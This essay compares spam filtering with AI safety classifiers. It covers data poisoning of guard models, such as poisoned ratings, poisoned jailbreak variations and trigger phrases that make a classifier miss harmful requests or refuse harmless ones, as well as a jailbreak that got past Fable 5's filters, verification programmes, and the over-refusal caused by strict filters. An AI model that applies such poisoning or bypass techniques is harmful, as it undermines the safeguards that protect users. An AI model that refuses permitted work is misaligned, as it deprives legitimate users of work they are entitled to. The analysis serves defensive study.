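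Gmail faced the same tactic. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that Google regularly saw advanced spammer groups report huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but didn't say how much spam they got through. So poisoning did happen outside the laboratory, mostly through false reports meant to get spam delivered.

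People also abuse feedback to get legitimate content penalised. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to damage the ranking of CNN's app. Bursztein advises companies to check whether complaints are genuine and combine them with other evidence before penalising content.

### Which AI training data outsiders can influence

An AI guardrail may learn from several kinds of data, and outsiders have very different amounts of control over them.

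| Training data | What an outsider controls |
|---|---|
| User ratings | The rating and the user's side of the conversation |
| Appeals against refusals | Which refusals to appeal, and the reasons given |
| Logged conversations | The requests, but usually not the labels |
| Synthetic examples based on real attacks | The attacks that the examples imitate |
| Synthetic examples based on written rules | Nothing directly |

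User ratings are the closest equivalent to the "not spam" button. Even honest ratings would push a guardrail towards allowing too much, because people dislike justified refusals as well as wrongful ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real case in which a user praised a model's replies to a jailbreak. The user may not have meant to poison the training data, but a model trained on the praise would be more likely to give such replies again.

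Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one attacker with an ordinary user's access could teach a small language model false facts using only prompts and votes. After training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. In another test, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led it to choose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them.

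The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim in only 16% of its answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap. When 10% of the comparisons in their training data were poisoned, models learned to rank the attacker's preferred answers higher, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote. However, Hillel and colleagues got their model to write insecure code in 60% of open-ended answers, perhaps because it could already write such code and only had to learn to prefer it. Neither test was about refusals, but a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests often still has the information needed to answer them. Loosening its refusals may therefore be more like the test with insecure code than the one with the invented animal.

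Appeals can be unreliable training data even though they take more effort than ratings, because a malicious user has more reason to appeal than an honest user who can simply ask something else. In the earlier example, the filter flags 950 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones. If everyone behind the harmful exchanges appeals and only 1% of the others do, about two-thirds of the appeals will come from malicious users, even though nearly all the flags were wrong. A developer can still use appeals to find possible errors, as long as a reviewer labels each appealed exchange.

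Controlling the labels on logged conversations only partly protects a filter from poisoning. The developer usually chooses those labels, so an attacker can't mark a harmful request as harmless. But the SpamBayes attackers couldn't change the labels either, and their emails still trained the filter to make mistakes, even though they were correctly labeled as spam.

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a method that AI developers use to respond quickly to new jailbreaks. When a developer discovers that a jailbreak got past the classifier, the developer has a language model write variations on it and trains the classifier on them. Huang and colleagues submitted jailbreaks that also misled the model writing the variations, though this let them influence only examples labelled harmful. The model wrote about three variations on each jailbreak, so 18 poisoned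 jailbreaks were enough to supply about 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples.

In separate attacks, they made the classifier block harmless questions and miss harmful requests. When they targeted particular subjects, the retrained classifier blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law and an average of 78% across five subjects, compared with about 5% of questions on other subjects. Without poisoning, it had blocked almost none. In another attack, it missed 96% of harmful requests that included a harmless phrase the attackers had chosen.

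Huang and colleagues tested the attacks on Llama Guard 4, an open guard model, so a company's own classifier might respond differently. They also tried two defences. In the first, a language model screened the jailbreaks before anyone used them. It missed about 10% of the poisoned ones, or roughly two in 18, and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. In the second, a model trained to ignore planted instructions wrote the variations. This worked better, cutting false positives on law questions from 98% to zero. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers expect that attackers who adapted to the defences would do considerably better.

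Synthetic examples based on written rules, like those Anthropic makes from its "constitution", are the hardest for outsiders to influence, because users don't vote on the rules or supply the conversations. The main risk is that an outsider could poison the model that writes the examples, since companies train language models on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. Synthetic examples based on captured jailbreaks are easier to influence, because an attacker may have written the jailbreak to poison the filter's training data.

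### Why more clean data may not help

A small number of poisoned documents can corrupt a model even when they make up a tiny fraction of its training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, the attack worked on every size, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

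They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later, much smaller stage of training in which developers teach a model to refuse. Here the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The SpamBayes formula suggests why. With 100 times as much mail, the surname in the earlier example would appear in 1,000 good messages, so 100 attack emails would raise its score only to 0.09. But if a trigger appears only in the attack emails, *g* is zero and the score is 1, however much other mail there is. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their poisoned ratings, which all pushed the model the same way while ordinary ratings were mostly about other things. More clean data is therefore a good defence against attacks on a filter's judgement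 of common requests, but a poor one against a rare trigger.

However, Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a trigger planted at the start of training would survive companies' later safety training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They showed that planting a trigger takes few documents, but not that anyone could do this to a finished commercial model.

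### Poisoning a model to make it refuse

Most research on poisoning AI systems is about making them give harmful answers. But an attacker can also try to make a system refuse legitimate requests, which amounts to a denial-of-service attack because honest users lose access to the system.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a few examples in which the assistant refused a harmless request. With ten examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57% of harmless requests, but GPT-4o refused only about 2%. With 20 examples and a trigger sentence added to the requests, GPT-3.5 refused 78% and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. The attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, so the likely attackers are insiders and outside data suppliers. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes using a similar attack to build bias into a model, by adding safety-training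 examples that teach it to refuse harmless questions.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao also caused false refusals without changing the model. An attacker who can tamper with the software that sends a user's requests can make Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of them by adding about 30 characters. The two defences the researchers tried made the attack less successful, but with either defence in place, the guard caught less than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones, even when nobody was attacking.

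A business could use poisoning to cause wrongful refusals that hurt a rival. Huang and colleagues poisoned a classifier so that it blocked 98% of harmless requests mentioning ChatGPT but only 19% of those mentioning Claude. They also point out that a surge in false positives may lead the developer to loosen the filter, which lets more harm through. Similarly, users may switch off a spam filter that blocks too many legitimate emails. A developer should therefore find out why false positives have risen before changing the threshold.

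### A checklist for each update

Bursztein's advice to spam engineers covers most of the following steps, and AI developers can take them in the same order.

1. Limit each account's influence. The developer can cap the number of examples that it takes from one account, or give each additional report less weight. If 250 poisoned examples are enough and the cap is five, the attacker needs 50 accounts. That isn't much of an obstacle when criminals buy and sell accounts in bulk, so the developer should also cap groups of accounts that behave alike. The same limits should apply to captured jailbreaks, since one person may have submitted many of them.

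2. Keep a trusted test set. It should contain known attacks and normal requests that staff have checked by hand, and nothing should enter it automatically from user feedback. The developer shouldn't release any version that does badly on it. The set needs examples from small groups of users, such as lawyers and microbiologists, because an attack on one subject won't affect the results for the others. It won't reveal a trigger that nobody thought to include.

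3. Compare error rates before and after each update. Running the old and new classifiers silently on the same traffic shows which requests they disagree about, and reviewers can check a sample of those. The developer should break the results down by subject. If one request in 10,000 is about a certain subject and the new version wrongly blocks 98% of those, the overall false positive rate rises only from 0.05% to about 0.06%. But in 100 million requests, that is about 9,800 new blocks on a single subject, which is hard to overlook.

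4. Keep the previous version ready. If an update turns out to be poisoned, the developer can switch back while it looks for the cause. Switching back also reopens whatever holes the update had closed, so the developer may need to watch for those attacks by other means in the meantime. The previous version may be poisoned too, if the bad data arrived gradually. It therefore helps to keep several older versions and a record of which data went into each, so that the developer can remove the bad examples and retrain.

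## Using the sender's identity and record as well as content

Spammers can very easily change a message's wording, as the experiments with padded spam showed. Changing where their mail comes from is harder, and acquiring a good record is harder still. Email providers therefore began judging the sender as well as the text.

The blocklists of the 1990s were an early version of this. A mail server can look up the numerical internet address of the connecting server in a blocklist and refuse a message before reading it, so disguising the text doesn't help spammers.

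If 10,000 customers of an internet provider share one address, blocking it because of one spammer also blocks the other 9,999. The spammer can move to another address or send from hijacked home computers, as the operators of the Storm botnet did, while the honest customers have to wait for someone to remove their provider from the blocklist.

A domain name, the part of an email address after the @, usually identifies a sender better than a numerical address does. For a long time, though, anyone could put any domain in the "From" line. Three standards now make that harder:

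- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a digital signature, which shows that the signing domain vouches for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts.
- **DMARC** lets the owner of a domain tell other providers what to do with mail that uses its name but fails these checks.

Authentication doesn't show that a sender is honest, since a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it correctly. It does let a provider keep a reliable record for each domain, including how often people reported its earlier mail as spam. The provider can then treat the same text differently depending on which company sent it. A new domain has no record, so providers often accept only a little of its mail at first and more as people show they want it.

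Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate their mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and keep the share of messages reported as spam below 0.3%. A shop that sends 10,000 messages a day reaches that limit with 30 complaints. Google later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users. Some of that fall came from legitimate senders who started authenticating their mail, so spam didn't necessarily fall by 65%.

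### How identity changes the probability of harm

AI developers need evidence about a user's identity and record more than email providers do, because honest and malicious users may ask for exactly the same thing. Anthropic points out that scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. It also warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

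Under Bayes' rule, knowing who is asking can change both the odds of harm before anyone reads the request and how strongly its wording counts as evidence.

Take a suspicious phrase that appears in 20% of harmful requests. Among unknown accounts, it appears in only 0.02% of harmless requests, so it is 1,000 times as common in harmful ones. Vetted laboratories use it in 10% of their harmless requests, because it describes their daily work, so there it is only twice as common in harmful ones. Suppose also that vetting makes harmful requests 100 times rarer. These invented figures give:

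| | Unknown accounts | Vetted laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 million | 1 million |
| Share that are harmful | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Harmful requests with the phrase | 200 | 0.02 |
| Harmless requests with the phrase | about 20,000 | about 100,000 |
| Chance that a request with the phrase is harmful | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 5 million |

If a miss is again as bad as 10,000 false positives, the filter should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A filter that can't distinguish the two groups has to treat them as one, with about 200 harmful requests among 120,000 harmless ones, or one in 600, so it blocks them all. A filter that also uses the sender's identity blocks only the unknown accounts. That removes 100,000 of the 120,000 wrongful blocks and adds an average of 0.02 misses, or one for every 50 batches of traffic this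 size. Changing the threshold alone can't do this, because the words are the same in both groups.

Laboratories' lower rate of harmful requests accounts for the smaller part of the improvement. If the phrase were as suspicious in a laboratory as elsewhere, that lower rate alone would reduce the chance of harm from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If laboratories sent harmful requests as often as everyone else, their habit of using the phrase innocently would still reduce it to 1 in 50,000. Knowing someone's occupation can therefore help even when the vetting is mediocre, as long as attackers don't start deliberately joining the group.

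A miss may also be worse when the user has a laboratory, because its equipment would let them act on the answer. If a miss were 100 times worse, the threshold for laboratories would drop to one in a million. The request's risk would still be one-fifth of that.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

Mythos 5 is the version of Fable 5 without cybersecurity filters. In June 2026 Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic planned to give a few biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters, so that each group would get only the access its work required.

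Anthropic has since set up programmes that people can apply to join. In November, it offered the latest version, described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only to users vetted through these programmes. The programme for security work, described in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), has three tiers. They cover penetration tests (simulated attacks authorised by a system's owner) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

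| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Identity or business check, multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Phishing-resistant login, background checks, controlled devices, evidence of the team's expertise |
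| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Further device controls, proof that Red Team Access isn't enough, a review involving the US government |

No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. The programme changes only the cybersecurity filters, so a verified security analyst who asks about virology gets the same treatment as anyone else. Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate approval to work for clients. It can't yet get approval for a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves.

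The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. By late August, Anthropic had enrolled its first participants, while other biologists and chemists were still limited to the weaker Opus models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, explains that participants get Mythos with biology safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all other safeguards stay on. Applicants must work in the life sciences and pass Anthropic's vetting. Anyone who uses a Mythos model must also, by default, let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

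### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of the Daybreak product suite, has two tiers. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, who use it to examine malware, review code and respond to incidents. Daybreak Red covers advanced security testing and research into new software flaws. Users may use either tier only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and companies may not pass their access on to customers.

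Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18 and to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that applicants go through a government ID check and identity checks like those banks use.

OpenAI measured how much each tier unlocks, using a test made up of advanced requests, such as ways to get around a login or gain extra privileges on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the results in August were:

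| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removes only the filters that run outside the model. Sol had also learned in training to refuse such requests, and it kept refusing them even after users had verified their identity. To serve verified testers, OpenAI had to train another model that refuses less. A developer that relies mainly on trained refusals will probably have to do the same, whereas one that relies on outside filters can change a setting for each account.

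The test wasn't designed to cover routine defence, so it provides little evidence about Blue's value there. It also measures only what approved users gain, not how many malicious applicants get approved.

OpenAI also has a smaller life sciences programme for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and intended use, then allows more detailed answers on dual-use topics while keeping some blocks in place. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause some researchers a lot of friction.

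### Waiting, identity documents and stored data

Vetting takes time that a defender may not have. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though heavy demand was slowing Red Team reviews in the autumn. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Hugging Face's staff needed help while investigating a break-in and couldn't have waited two weeks.

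Organisations can avoid most of this problem by applying before they need access, much as a company planning a large mailing builds up its domain's record first. Anthropic also gives applicants a lower tier, if they qualify for one, while it considers them for a higher one. But organisations have to foresee the need, and approval helps little if they haven't finished the setup before an attack. At many organisations an administrator must assign the access to particular staff, and OpenAI's version stays off until someone turns it on.

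Identity checks also have drawbacks. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Some security researchers work under pseudonyms, and others may not want an AI company to link their passport to a list of the flaws they are studying. The companies can reply that most people never need to apply. Anthropic's ordinary models will review code and help to fix known problems without verification, so the checks apply to people who want riskier help. But if the ordinary filters often block routine defence, people have to hand over documents to get around the developer's false positives.

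Data retention worries companies more, because a security firm's conversations may describe unfixed holes in a client's systems. Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping these conversations, because an attacker can split a project into many harmless-looking requests, and nobody can connect them once they're deleted. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data, records every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

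It is also building a system that keeps the data in storage that the customer controls. Until that is ready, some customers that are already exempt from retention can stay exempt. This helps large companies more than independent researchers, who are unlikely to have negotiated an exemption.

### Small and foreign users

Strict requirements exclude some honest people along with the dishonest ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve their higher tiers for organisations. As of late November, OpenAI's Blue tier reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only its Red tier did so on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Independent researchers therefore had to choose between the better model and the looser filter.

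Anthropic makes some allowance for small firms. A penetration-testing company without a well-known accreditation can still get Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, describes its services publicly, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Accepting different kinds of evidence for the same fact is sensible, but a new firm with one excellent tester would still not qualify.

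Foreign users face obstacles that better evidence can't remove. Export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations once the government approved. Mythos 5.1 was also limited to US organisations when it came out in September. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

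Blocking by country is like blocking a whole internet provider because of one customer, and is hard to defend on base rates alone. Even if laboratories in some country were ten times as likely to send harmful requests as the vetted laboratories in the example, a request containing the suspicious phrase would have only a 1-in-500,000 chance of being harmful, far below the threshold.

The companies' better argument is that an honest applicant may lose control of the access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or legally compel an organisation to share them. The program also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A laboratory's good record is weak evidence about what its government will do. Even so, a refused applicant needs to know whether the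 problem is a missing document or their country, because they can fix only the missing document.

### Stolen and rented accounts

Looser filtering makes a verified account worth stealing, and a very small number of stolen accounts can cancel the whole benefit of vetting. Suppose thieves control one in 1,000 vetted laboratory accounts, and half of what they send is harmful. If these accounts are as busy as the others, about one request in 2,000 from the vetted group is now harmful, instead of one in 10 million. A request containing the suspicious phrase then has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, ten times the threshold for blocking.

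This is why the programmes put so much effort into login security. A thief who tricks someone into revealing a password still can't log in without the physical key, and an access key that expires within a week is worth less on the black market. In 2025, Anthropic said it paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials. OpenAI can also withdraw a person's access if their account no longer has a qualifying key.

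Security keys do much less against renting, since the owner can lend the key or type in the renter's requests for a fee. Background checks and the risk of losing access may deter some people. Otherwise the developer has to notice a change in how the account is used, for example when a laboratory that has always studied plant diseases starts asking how to break into a bank. That requires some record of earlier use, so keeping less of it makes stolen and rented accounts harder to catch.

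Vetting can also fail without an attacker. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, fixed it, and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. A developer should therefore count both the honest applicants its vetting turns away and the dangerous ones it lets in, just as it counts both kinds of error in its filters.

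OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures won't prevent all misuse and says they work alongside its other safeguards. Anthropic bans the worst activities at every tier. For requests that almost no honest professional would make, such as help with extortion, the filter loses little by ignoring who is asking.

### New users without a record

Most people who use a chatbot will never join a verification programme. When someone opens a new account and asks about a pathogen, the filter may have little evidence beyond the wording of the question.

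An AI developer can limit how many requests a new account sends, much as email providers limit mail from new domains. This slows down anyone who needs thousands of attempts to find a jailbreak, but it does little to stop someone who needs only a few answers.

Waiting for an account to build up a record helps less than it might seem. Suppose 95% of honest accounts have a clean history after six months, and so do half of malicious accounts, because their owners asked only harmless questions, such as ones about recipes and homework, while they waited. A clean history then cuts the odds of harm roughly in half. In the earlier example, the chance that an unknown account's request is harmful falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 190, which is still more than 50 times the threshold.

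The students, hobbyists and unaffiliated scientists who sent the 20,000 harmless requests in that example would therefore still be blocked. To help them, the developer has to make the classifier more accurate at classifying requests from their content, or make a flag less disruptive to the person who triggers it.

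## Retuning the filter after release

When a developer announces that its filter now blocks far fewer harmless requests, the classifier may have become better at recognising harm, or the developer may only have raised the threshold for blocking, which lets more harmful requests through as well. Users notice the same improvement in both cases, because the harmful requests that the filter misses are in other people's conversations.

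### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

Suppose a filter handles 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and one miss is as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks. With invented error rates, the two changes might look like this:

| | Wrongful blocks | Misses | Total cost, in wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 50,000 (0.5%) | 5 (5%) | 100,000 |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 10,000 (0.1%) | 15 (15%) | 160,000 |
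| Better classifier | 10,000 (0.1%) | 4 (4%) | 50,000 |

Raising the threshold and using the better classifier each remove 80% of the wrongful blocks, but raising the threshold also triples the misses and increases the total harm. It avoids 40,000 wrongful blocks but adds ten misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less bad than 4,000 wrongful blocks. The better classifier improves on the old filter however bad a miss is, because it makes fewer errors of both kinds.

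A developer who set a filter's threshold too strictly should loosen it. But the developer then has to argue that the extra harmful content the filter misses is worth accepting, and nobody can judge that argument without knowing how much there is.

A developer can also change the rules about what the filter should block. If the rules start allowing a type of request, the filter stops blocking it, and the requests that get through no longer count as misses. The reported error rates can improve even though the classifier is no more accurate and the answers are just as useful to an attacker.

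Gmail's spam filter is an example of a better classifier. Spammers misspell words and swap letters for look-alike symbols, and a filter that treats each spelling as a separate word has to learn every disguise separately. Google's RETVec is a text encoder, the part of a classifier that turns words into numbers. It works from a word's characters, and Google trained it to give similar numbers to a word and its misspellings. In 2023, Google reported that Gmail's filter caught more spam and blocked less legitimate mail after RETVec replaced the previous encoder, a combination that moving a threshold can't achieve. This was probably because the filter could rely more on what a message meant and less on odd spelling, which many legitimate senders also use.

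Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 several times between June and September 2026, and most of the changes are harder to classify than Gmail's.

### June: a wide margin and a suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with deliberately cautious filters, which sent requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. In biology and chemistry, it mainly changed the rules, diverting most requests about either subject instead of blocking only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that the narrower rules were enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and the model had become better at real laboratory problems. It said it hoped to narrow the filters as soon as possible.

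Anthropic made the safety margin for cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin also protects against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get the model to do only slightly more than the filter allows. If the filter starts blocking well before requests become dangerous, these jailbreaks reach only requests that are probably harmless.

Anthropic published the results of attacks on the filters, but no estimate of how many harmful requests got through in real use. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. One partner sent harmful single requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the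 requests. These results suggest that the filters were hard to beat, as expected with such a wide margin.

Within two days, Anthropic said it was adjusting its biology and cybersecurity classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests. This was part of its statement about making the hidden limits on AI research visible, which *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces.

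On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

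According to Anthropic, the breach gave attackers almost nothing. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Under Anthropic's draft framework for grading jailbreaks, that would mean no capability gain and the lowest severity level. Yet the miss kept Anthropic's best model off the market for 19 days. An internet provider put on a blocklist because of one spammer is in a similar position, since the blocking can do far more damage than the spam. A developer who estimates the harm from a miss only by what an attacker gains will leave out the damage caused by the reaction.

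The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) highlighted that figure, which is equivalent to a miss rate of under 1%, but only for one known technique. Anthropic also said the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say by how much.

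Although Anthropic had trained a new classifier, the result resembled a stricter threshold, with fewer misses of one kind and more false positives. Retraining a classifier doesn't necessarily make it better overall. If weaker models could already give the same answers, blocking those answers prevented very little harm, and even a modest number of interrupted coding sessions would outweigh that benefit. The change makes more sense as a condition for making the model available again to all its other users.

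Some of those users thought the model itself had got worse. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking firm took a day to show that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### August: new rules for biology

On August 7, Anthropic said it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. By then, people often joked about the old filter. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the filter had also stopped some users' sessions partway through a task because of harmless requests.

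Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, made new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on them.

The effect on a particular user depends on what the filter had been blocking. If biology accounted for 80% of a product's fallbacks, an 85% cut in those fallbacks would remove 68% of the total. If it accounted for 10%, as it might in a tool for programmers, the cut would remove only 8.5%.

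Anthropic said the classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which would make this a real improvement. But its diagram also shows the boundary moving to allow requests the filter used to block as a precaution. The launch filter had blocked nearly the whole subject, and narrowing a filter that broad will remove many false positives even with a mediocre classifier.

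Anthropic didn't give a miss rate, which would help show how much was due to each. It said only that it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. If the old filter caught 99 of 100 harmful requests and the new one caught 95, that description would fit both, even though the new one would miss five times as many.

The meaning of the 85% figure also changed within a month. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic described it as the reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two reductions are the same only if hardly any of the original fallbacks came from professional research, which the filter continued to divert. If 10% did and all of those remained, an 85% cut in the total would require a cut of about 94% in the rest. The discrepancy isn't serious, but readers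 need the same measure each time to compare updates.

### September: fewer blocks in cybersecurity

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it announced that the model's cybersecurity filters produced 60% fewer false positives, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* repeated the figure. Later in the same announcement, Anthropic described the 60% as a fall in interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool, and interventions include correct blocks as well as wrongful ones.

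Part of the fall came from a rule change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. It still wasn't allowed to develop exploits or to search compiled programs for flaws, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Anthropic had already made the same change for Claude Opus 5, whose filters otherwise matched Fable 5's.

Anthropic didn't say how much of the 60% drop in interventions came from allowing source-code searches. Suppose the old filter intervened 100 times and the new one 40 times. If 40 of the original interventions were on those searches, the other interventions fell from 60 to 40, or by a third. If only 10 were, the others fell from 90 to 40, or by 56%.

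Under the new rule, Anthropic would also permit much of what led to the June suspension, provided the flaws were in source code. When the security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker, the model identified flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them. This was allowed in September, although it would have counted as getting past the filter in June. The attacker got no working exploits.

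The evidence of a real improvement is better here than in August, because the system card for Fable 5.1 covers both kinds of error. To measure false positives, Anthropic took cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and had an AI grader pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as fixing known flaws or responding to an incident. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's had. To measure misses, Anthropic ran the classifiers on harmful requests, and they caught essentially all of them.

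A perfect test score can't show whether a filter has got better or slightly worse, though. Zero misses among 300 examples, for instance, would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1%. Anthropic also had an automated attacker try to get harmful hacking tasks done, with up to 400 attempts per run to get the model's help. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. A better classifier should produce this combination of similar robustness and fewer wrongful blocks, even if the new rules explain some of it.

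Whether something counts as a miss can still depend on the rules. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic's review found that these consisted of requests its rules allow, although in four cases the testers ended up with a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. The filters therefore missed little or nothing under the rules, but had four failures if judged by what the testers obtained. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well alone.

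Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and its filters still triggered more often than those of Opus 5. On a benchmark of practical computing tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters, scored 60.9%. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so the filters removed more than half of the model's lead over Opus 5. paddo objected that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

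### October and November: looking for misses while the model improves

In October, Anthropic described a way to find harmful conversations that its other filters miss. After Claude answers, the system prompts it to assess whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that, at a false positive rate of 1%, Fable 5's assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

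A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for a filter that blocks people, but here a flag mainly helps decide what to review. The method had been running since June and had found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. It also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. However, the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so harm that neither flags doesn't count as a miss.

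In November, Fable 5.2 brought customers a faster and cheaper model but kept the same basic division between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, and directs organisations that need more to its expanded verification programmes.

A more capable model can justify a stricter filter even if the classifier hasn't changed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account of an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems, including one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. If the harm from a miss grew in proportion to the time saved, which is only a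 rough guess, it would be about 1.8 times as high, and the threshold would need to fall by a little under half. A developer that improves its classifier may therefore have to use some of the improvement to catch more harm, leaving less of it to reduce wrongful refusals.

### Whether to launch wide and narrow later

Anthropic justifies the wide margin by arguing that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Most people who use it for law, finance or programming would have gone without it in the meantime, and biologists would have been using Opus anyway. thezvi defended the launch on much the same grounds.

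The two errors also differ in how easily a developer can undo them. Loosening an overly strict filter stops the harm to new users the same day, but tightening a loose one can't take back an answer that has already helped someone make a weapon. A strict filter's mistakes are also much easier to find than a loose filter's, because blocked users complain and reviewers can read what it flagged.

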